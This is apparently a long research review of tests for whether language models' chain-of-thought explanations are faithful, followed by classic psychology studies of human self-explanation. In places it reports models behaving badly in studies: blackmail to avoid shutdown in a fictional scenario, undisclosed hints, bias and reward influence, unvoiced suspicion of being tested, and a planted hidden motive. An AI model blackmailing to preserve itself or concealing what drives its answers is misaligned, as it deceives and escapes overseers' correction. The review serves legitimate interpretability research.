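Hints can also affect answers without changing them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, took three small models and 800 combinations of a question and a suggested answer for each. They asked each question hundreds of times, with and without a line attributing the suggestion to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. If p is the chance that the model picks an option unprompted, its log-odds are

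log(p / (1 − p))

On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount for any p between 0.1 and 0.9. If that amount were 1, a 10 per cent chance would become 23 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance 73 per cent. The professor's hints had the largest effect, but the dog's had about as much effect as the friend's.

The hint test usually compares one answer with another, so it misses many of these smaller shifts and attributes some random changes to the hint. Guo and colleagues measured influence but not whether the models disclosed it, though a few of the chains of thought they quote are candid. One Qwen model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." If the dog's opinion did decide the answer, this explanation is faithful, even though the reason is a bad one.

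*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a chain's failure to mention a hint does not by itself prove that the chain is unfaithful. The hint test also does not measure everything one might want from a chain, such as whether it matches the model's later behavior. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's stated reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". A chain could fit that description by correctly stating what the model will do next, but still omit what led the model to do it.

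### Changing the facts in the question

The hint test can detect only the influence that the researcher planted. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead vary the facts already in a question and compare their actual effects on the model's answer with the effects its explanations imply.

Matton and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5 two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of qualities. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85 per cent of cases and their age in 62 per cent, but never their gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 now preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations still did not mention gender, though one cited her greater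 age and experience as an advantage.

To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's symptoms, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. For a question x and a concept C, the real effect is

CE(x, C) = average of D( answers to the changed question ‖ answers to x )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the change makes no difference to the model's answers. The effect that the explanations imply, EE(x, C), is how often they present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts. It approaches 1 when the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence, and falls below zero when it tends to cite the ones that matter less.

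One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations always cited the men's tasks. But changing the tasks had hardly any effect on its answers (0.03). Changing the men's wealth had a large effect (0.64), though the explanations never cited wealth as a reason. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34.

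The GPT models explained their refusal to choose by saying that the question was ambiguous. The question was ambiguous, but when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth and left the ambiguity, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help, so the mention of wealth had contributed to the refusal. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. Such training may well be desirable, but the models' explanations did not reveal its influence.

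Some explanations of medical answers were also misleading. One exam question concerns a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10 on its answers. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32.

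| Model | Average faithfulness, social-bias questions | Average faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored best on both sets, but each set had only 30 questions and the margins of error overlap heavily. On the social-bias questions, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. The average score also doesn't show what kind of fault a model has. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training. Matton and colleagues changed one concept at a time, so they could miss a concept's influence if another concept had the same effect, as with the lender whose applicant qualified on two separate grounds.

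### Editing the chain of thought

Other researchers keep the question the same and change the model's written reasoning. If a model asked for a triangle's perimeter has written that the sides are 5, 12 and 13, a researcher can change the 13 to 14 and let the model continue. An answer of 31 suggests that the model used the altered line, while 30 suggests that it reached the answer another way.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues made this approach prominent in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the final answers changed. According to Young's summary, the answers depended on the chain much more for some tasks than for others.

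An edited chain contains text that the model would not have written, so its response may be untypical. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by resampling. They keep a chain up to a certain step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they include the next step and do the same again. The importance of that step, which they call its advantage, is

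advantage = (share reaching the original answer with the step) − (share without the step fixed in place)

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check, and the two statements looked equally important. The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent.

When Du and colleagues ran the smallest of their Qwen3 models on maths problems without its long-reasoning mode, only about 2 per cent of its steps clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Hard competition problems almost always produced at least one such step, while easy ones often produced none. Language models asked to pick out the important steps by reading the text did poorly, and the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the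 noise in the measurements.

Du and colleagues then combined resampling with a hint. They gave the same small model, this time in long-reasoning mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting that the author was not. Agreement with the cue's verdict rose from 37 to 95 per cent, while the share of chains containing at least one step that mattered fell from 58 to 15 per cent. In most of the cued cases, including some in which the chain mentioned the cue, the model was almost certain to give its answer before it began to reason.

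The model may still need a step that has no advantage. For example, it may need a certain subtotal to finish a calculation, but if it would have written that subtotal in every rerun, fixing it in place changes nothing. Du and colleagues accept that their measure can miss steps the model used, since it identifies only the points at which the answer was not yet settled.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) left the chain of thought intact but blocked the model's access to it while it produced the answer. If the answer depends on the chain, the model's answer probabilities should shift a good deal. To check this measure, they compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent. They expected blocking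 the chain to affect Qwen more, but it affected Qwen less.

Another of their measures did rank Qwen first. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of the chain. They treated this measure as the more reliable one, partly because it agreed with the hint test. That is reasonable, but it makes the agreement weak evidence for either method. A model can disclose a hint in a chain it barely uses, or depend heavily on a chain that omits the hint.

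### Tracing the computation

Tests that change the question can't detect every unfaithful explanation. They would miss, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's unfaithful account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. All correct methods of addition give the same answers, just as the two lenders approved the same applicants for different reasons, so researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to find out which method it used.

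In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable. To find out what an arithmetic feature responds to, they ran the model on a grid of sums and recorded which sums activated the feature. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size, some to particular pairs of last digits, and some to totals within a certain range.

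They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph is a hypothesis about causes, so they tested it by suppressing or boosting features and checking whether the model's output changed as predicted.

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main parallel paths. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits, retrieving the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

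The model's explanation omits the estimate and how the two paths combined, and it describes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. They traced only part of the computation, so they cannot rule out that something like carrying also took place, but the two paths account for the answer without it.

Tracing can also add detail to a hint test. In the trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues recount, Claude worked backwards from a hinted answer of 4. The written solution needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, and the graph showed that the model had derived this value from the hint. The hint test alone could have shown that the model used the hint without crediting it, but not which step it had made up to fit.

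## What does passing or failing such a test prove?

When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its explanation omits a cause. An explanation can also misstate a cause by naming a factor that made no difference, and it can have either fault without the other. The lender's explanation "We approved you for your income and savings" omits the postcode whether the threshold is 5 or 3. If the threshold is 5, the explanation is also a misstatement, because the applicant's income and savings made no difference. If it is 3, they were enough to get her the loan, so the explanation is incomplete but true. Someone who checked only whether the bank mentioned the postcode would give the explanation the same mark in both cases.

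### Does an omission make the rest false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers who rely on the hint test make this mistake. A language model performs many computations in parallel, and a chain of thought compresses them into a single sequence of words, so it has to leave things out. A chain that omits the hint may still accurately describe the part of the process it covers.

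To test this, they gave hints to three small Llama and Gemma models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the chains failed to mention it, in every combination of model, hint and question set they used. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. A chain passed if the answer changed, because the model had then been relying on it. In many of the combinations, more than 20 per cent of the chains passed, and 60 per cent did for one Llama model when the hint was a black square beside an option. In the second test, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

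They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, the old chain the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain the one it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

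Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10 per cent chance with the old chain and no hint. If swapping in the new chain raises this to 40 per cent, still without the hint, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when hidden data revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

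*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a chain of thought can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't mention. The researchers found 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of that chain, then the first two sentences, and so on, letting it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often precedes a second thought, 30 per cent less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

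They found something similar when Qwen3-8B assessed identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. The names changed the course of the model's reasoning, which almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. One of the arguments that most reduced a candidate's chance of an interview was that the candidate was overqualified. That argument may really have contributed to a rejection, but a candidate who read it would not learn whether their name had made the model more likely to raise it.

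Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that an omission does not make the rest of a chain false. But their experiments show only that the chain helped produce the answer, not that it describes how the answer came about. A one-sided argument can lead a model to its answer without revealing why the argument was one-sided. The chain may faithfully report which argument led the model to D, but an explanation of why the model chose D when it would otherwise have chosen B has to include the hint.

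They also suggest that models often omit a hint because one chain gives them too little room. They generated 128 chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the Gemma model with the professor hint, that chance was close to 90 per cent when k was 16. They take the rise with k as evidence that the single chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

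This is weak evidence, because the figure can't fall as k grows. If every chain had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user who reads one chain would still learn of the hint only about one time in eight. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate this objection and reply that if disclosure were due to luck, the figures for the other two hints would also have risen, whereas they stayed almost flat. But the figures would also stay nearly flat for a hint that the model almost never mentions.

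Barez and colleagues answer Zaman and Srivastava in a single sentence. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. This doesn't rebut the argument, since a chain can be risky to rely on without containing a false statement. But it is a good reason for caution when the chain omits a factor the reader would object to, such as a defendant's postcode.

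Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe some chains as "lossy, not false", meaning the model used a shortcut it didn't report, and they consider such chains useful if researchers validate them. One of their examples is Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. It doesn't fit the label well, because Claude's claim to have carried the 1 looks like a misstatement as well as an omission.

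### Can a test of outputs reveal the reasoning?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) raise a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Most tests of faithfulness compare a model's answers with its explanations, and both are outputs. The two argue that such tests measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation matches its inner workings. They compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns.

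The objection is convincing when a model passes. For example, no test of the two lenders' decisions could show which lender added up points and which stopped at the postcode.

It is less convincing when a model fails. GPT-3.5 usually preferred whichever nursing candidate was a woman, and its explanations never mentioned gender. Gender must have influenced its answers, so researchers don't need to know how a model works to find that its explanation left out a cause.

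CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's internals, as Parcalabescu and Frank say, but it still only compares which parts of the input mattered to the answer and to the explanation. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 depended on those two numbers, and its explanation about carrying the 1 presumably did too. The two patterns of dependence could therefore match closely even though the explanation was wrong.

To support a claim about an internal step, researchers need to change that step and see whether the model responds as the claim predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's research. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal activity suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the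 pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have changed its answer.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers found these patterns using a substitute model trained to imitate the original. If the substitute worked differently, their map of the original could be wrong. But the original model gave the answer Sacramento, so the result does not rest on the substitute alone. If the swap had changed nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a "Hydra effect", in which a model that loses one route to an answer uses another, so the original route may have mattered even if blocking it has no effect.

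### Who decides whether a chain mentions the hint?

Judges disagree about what counts as failing a hint test, which makes a failure weaker evidence. When Young scored the same chains of thought in three ways, the share judged to acknowledge the hint was 74.4 per cent with the word search alone, 82.6 per cent with the word search and panel, and 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

For individual models, the choice of method could matter much more. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the word search and panel, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A researcher who used only one method could reach the wrong conclusion about which of two models explains itself more faithfully.

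The disagreements were systematic. For the professor hint, the word search and panel accepted 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. Young describes a common pattern in which a chain mentions the professor but presents its matching answer as independently reached, which counts as an acknowledgement only if a mention is enough.

Young considers both standards defensible and concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. His results show that the published rates depend partly on the scoring method, but judges can disagree about a chain even when there is a fact about what caused the answer. In these cases the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim that the hint did not influence it is probably false. Sonnet's standard is better here, because a chain that mentions a cause and denies its influence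 has not explained the answer faithfully.

Sonnet was not always stricter, however. Young describes a chain that referred only to the "expected format" of an answer, and Sonnet counted this as acknowledging hidden data. Young had no human judgements to compare with the three methods, so he could not say which was right most often.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, an open-weight OpenAI model, against their own reading of the chains. It agreed with them 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the chains that mentioned it. A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be poor at spotting disclosures if disclosures are rare. The paper's findings held when the main tests were repeated using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

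Young recommends that researchers use at least two methods and publish the range of results, which here is 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Small differences between models mean little without this check, and differences between studies that used different judges mean even less.

### Would the model have written the edited text?

Barez and colleagues note that if editing a chain of thought changes the answer, the cause may be the strangeness of the edited text rather than the loss of a step that mattered.

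Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits can also have too little effect. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences into the model's chain of thought, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from the same model's chains on other runs. All of them had very little effect on the rate of blackmail. They then let the model continue from the same point many times and selected sentences with the desired meaning from its output. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

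Many of the inserted sentences seem to have had no effect because they did not fit what the model had just written. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4 per cent of those the model had produced. An unchanged answer after a researcher inserts a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model's answers don't depend on its reasoning.

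Resampling can also help find misstatements. The models in the blackmail scenario sometimes wrote that their survival took precedence over ethical considerations, which looks like an explanation of what they did next. Macar and colleagues removed these statements and resampled until nothing similar came back, which usually took no more than four attempts. The models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences in which a model planned how to use the affair had more effect on its decision.

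Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes. That is a fair reading of the role those statements played, but it does not show that the models had no tendency to protect themselves. The same researchers' work on hints shows that something can influence a whole chain of thought without appearing in it.

### Can researchers read the internal states instead?

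If a model's explanations are unreliable, an obvious alternative is to translate its internal states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system at Anthropic that does this. An activation is a long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in its computation. One network, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a short English description. Another, the reconstructor, takes only the description as input and estimates the original numbers.

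Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The researchers train them together to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(V(h)) is the activation the reconstructor builds from that description. The expression measures the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

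The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are in English because the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

In one of their examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, made by a separate method, supported this account. The descriptions had led the researchers to a cause that Claude's answer left out.

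The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. They also warn that the verbaliser could infer things the activation does not contain, because it is a full language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that false claims about the text are easy to catch, but those about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

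Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness follows from how the system is scored. They imagine a description that says the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half identifies the state, and if the reconstructor needs nothing more, the second half could be missing or false without making the rebuilt activation any worse.

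Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards words that help the reconstructor get roughly the right result, rather than truth itself, and that true claims do well because they usually help. The experiment covered only claims about the text, so it could not show whether the system describes the model's reasoning correctly.

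Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, the verbaliser's description suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to Claude's actual state. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

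That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another of their experiments is more informative. They told Claude that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the verbaliser's descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered Claude's state to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit named no number for it to repeat. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

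Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show the states influenced what Claude did, but deny that this confirms everything in the descriptions. The state whose description mentioned a reward might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers. More importantly, the evidence came from changing Claude's state and watching its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

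Their criticism is sound, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree with it in practice. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses and try to confirm them in other ways, but this is hardest in the cases that matter most. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5 per cent of the transcripts that Claude suspected a test, and on seven of these Claude never said so. These signs became less common on some evaluations when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would show the same decline.

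Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them. Researchers could score these attempts because they had planted the motive and knew what it was. They can't score an auditor this way when they only suspect that an ordinary model has a hidden motive.

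Reading internal states therefore gives researchers another explanation to test. Šekrst and Geld suggest marking which parts of a description identify a state and which parts cover what it does. Researchers could then edit a claim about what the state does, rebuild the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
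|---|---|---|
| Adding a hint | The explanation omits something that changed the answer, if the judge has read it correctly | Whether the other reasons it gives made any difference |
| Changing a fact in the question | The explanation gives the fact too much or too little weight | Whether the model used the fact in the way it described |
| Editing the chain of thought | The model did not need the original text, or it ignored an edit that did not fit | Whether the text describes the reasoning, or the edit merely confused the model |
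| Resampling from a step | The model would probably have reached the same answer without fixing that step in place | What led the model to write the step |
| Changing an internal state | The state does not have the claimed role, or another route took over | Whether the explanation omits other causes |
| Rebuilding a state from its description | The description does not contain enough information to identify the state | Whether it is right about what the state does |

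## What did the classic experiments find about people's explanations of themselves?

Psychologists ran versions of the hint test on people long before language models existed. They changed something about a situation, measured whether the change affected what people did, and asked them why they had done it. A researcher can give a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, but a person who has solved a puzzle can't come to it fresh again. Psychologists therefore usually compare groups, which can show that a factor influenced people in a group but not which ones.

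### The swaying cord

Maier (1931), in *Reasoning in Humans*, hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room and asked 61 students, one at a time, to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Chairs, poles and extension cords in the room made several solutions easy. Maier was interested in a harder one, in which the student tied a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

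Twenty-four students found this solution unaided. When others had been stuck for some time, Maier walked to the window and brushed against the cord on his way, making it sway. After this hint, and in a few cases a further one, 23 more students found the solution, on average 42 seconds after the hint that worked. Only seven of the 23 said the swaying cord had helped, even when Maier questioned them further.

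Some of the other 16 may have been right to leave out the hint. Maier gave 55 other people as much time as they wanted, and 80 per cent of those who found the pendulum did so within ten minutes. At that rate, we would expect about six students in the main experiment to find it after ten minutes without a hint. With the hint, 23 did, so it probably helped most of them, and most of the 16 probably left out a cause of their solution.

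These omissions do not show that people misjudge the effects of things they have noticed. Eleven of the 16 said Maier might have moved the cord but they had paid no attention, and four said they had not seen it sway.

The experiment owes much of its fame to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which described it in stronger terms than Maier had. In a side experiment, Maier also twirled a weight on a cord, a hint that had proved much less effective. According to Nisbett and Wilson, everyone who saw this useless hint first credited it and denied that the swaying cord had played any role. Maier reports only that three people credited the twirling and did not mention the swaying cord, not that they denied its influence. If the twirling really did nothing for them, their explanations contained a misstatement as well as an omission, but three people is a very small sample.

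Nisbett and Wilson also quote students who said "It just dawned on me" and a psychology professor who had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. They present these as explanations of solutions that followed the hint. In Maier's paper, however, the quotations come from people who solved the problem without the hint, so they had no hint to leave out of their accounts. But Maier adds that the people who overlooked the hint gave similar accounts.

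### The stockings

The best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments was presented as a consumer survey in a shop. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard or were talking to a madman. A similar effect appeared when 378 people were asked about four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson discovered both effects by accident while studying whether the smell of a garment mattered.

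A shopper could not sensibly offer position as a reason, since being on the right does not show that a pair of stockings is well made. Someone asked to explain a judgment of quality may take this as a request to defend it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop a more fundamental objection, first made in 1978. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair to the previous one unless it seems worse. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the right. Her rule is about quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say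 that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

The objection makes shoppers' failure to mention position less serious. A shopper can correctly describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison favoured one pair, just as a model's explanation can include its argument but omit the hint behind it. But the objection doesn't make shoppers' denials true. If a shopper would have rejected the same pair on the left of the table, position made a difference, however it influenced her. She would also be wrong to say that she chose the pair because it had a finer knit, though her belief that it did may well have helped to decide her choice. Newell and Shanks's rule is a guess, since Nisbett and Wilson did not ask people whether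 they had compared the stockings this way.

The experiment also can't show whose explanations were wrong, because about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had made no difference.

### Causes that had no effect

Nisbett and Wilson also looked for misstatements. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the passage's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

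In another study, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. Students who watched an out-of-focus version judged its influence more accurately. The poor focus had no detectable effect either, and only 27 per cent of them said it had lowered a rating.

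Nearly everyone asked about the crib reported a change in the same direction, so their answers can't be explained by individual effects that cancelled out in the average. But the scene about a drowned baby may have been so upsetting that the scale had little room to register any further effect. The questions were also leading, because a student asked how a passage affected her may assume that it was supposed to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that this could have contributed to the results. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go further and argue that the evidence does not hold up once we allow for such pressure.

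In one experiment, some students denied a real influence on their judgment and reported a false one. The students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His accent was essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found it attractive and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that their dislike of him had affected their rating of his accent. They said his accent had made them dislike him, reversing cause and effect.

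Saying that the students reversed cause and effect may overstate the result. The experiment shows that disliking the man lowered their ratings of his accent, but every student heard the accent, so it can't show that the accent had no effect on how much they liked him. As a group, the students were wrong to deny that their dislike affected their ratings, but they may have been partly right that the accent affected how much they liked him.

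We can't tell from these studies how often people explain themselves wrongly, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, many that they expected to be irrelevant did have one, and their own predictions were generally no better than the participants' reports.

### Could an outsider have said the same?

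If people observe the causes of their own decisions, they ought to explain those decisions better than someone who can only guess. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether it mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged her intelligence, her sympathy for other people's problems, her flexibility and how much they liked her, then said how each of the five factors had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements.

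The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

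Participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Neither group did well on the other three judgements, and they made similar mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were doing the same thing. They argued that people explain a decision by looking for a plausible cause, which they draw from theories shared within their culture. On this view, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has worked out why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. His explanation may well be true, but if so, it is because the theory happens to fit. People tend to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit him.

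This would produce plausible self-explanations that are faithful only by chance. It would also explain why they feel like observation, since people do have private knowledge of what they were attending to, feeling or planning. Nisbett and Wilson think people mistake this for direct knowledge of the process that produced the decision.

The matching answers are weaker evidence than they look, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes, as the two lenders did. A participant might have known by introspection that the applicant's academic record had impressed her, while an outsider guessed it. Adair and Spinner likewise argue that the similarity between the two groups can't settle whether participants had access to their own thinking. The errors about liking, sympathy and flexibility do count against such access, because a participant who could see the real influences should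 not have made the outsiders' mistakes.

Even there, each correlation is calculated from five averages, one for each detail. If the spilled coffee put one participant off and endeared the person to another, both could have reported this correctly, and the averages would not have shown it. Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which participants did predict better than outsiders.

### The wrong photograph

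Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual explanations that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why they had picked it. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

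Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. The rate was no more than 26 per cent even when counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. People were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike, but they did better with unlimited viewing time than with two or five seconds.

Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice that a chosen photograph has been swapped "choice blindness". Some people who missed a swap defended the photograph with features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which can't be why he picked her. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to test, such as praise for nice eyes, which could apply to nearly any face.

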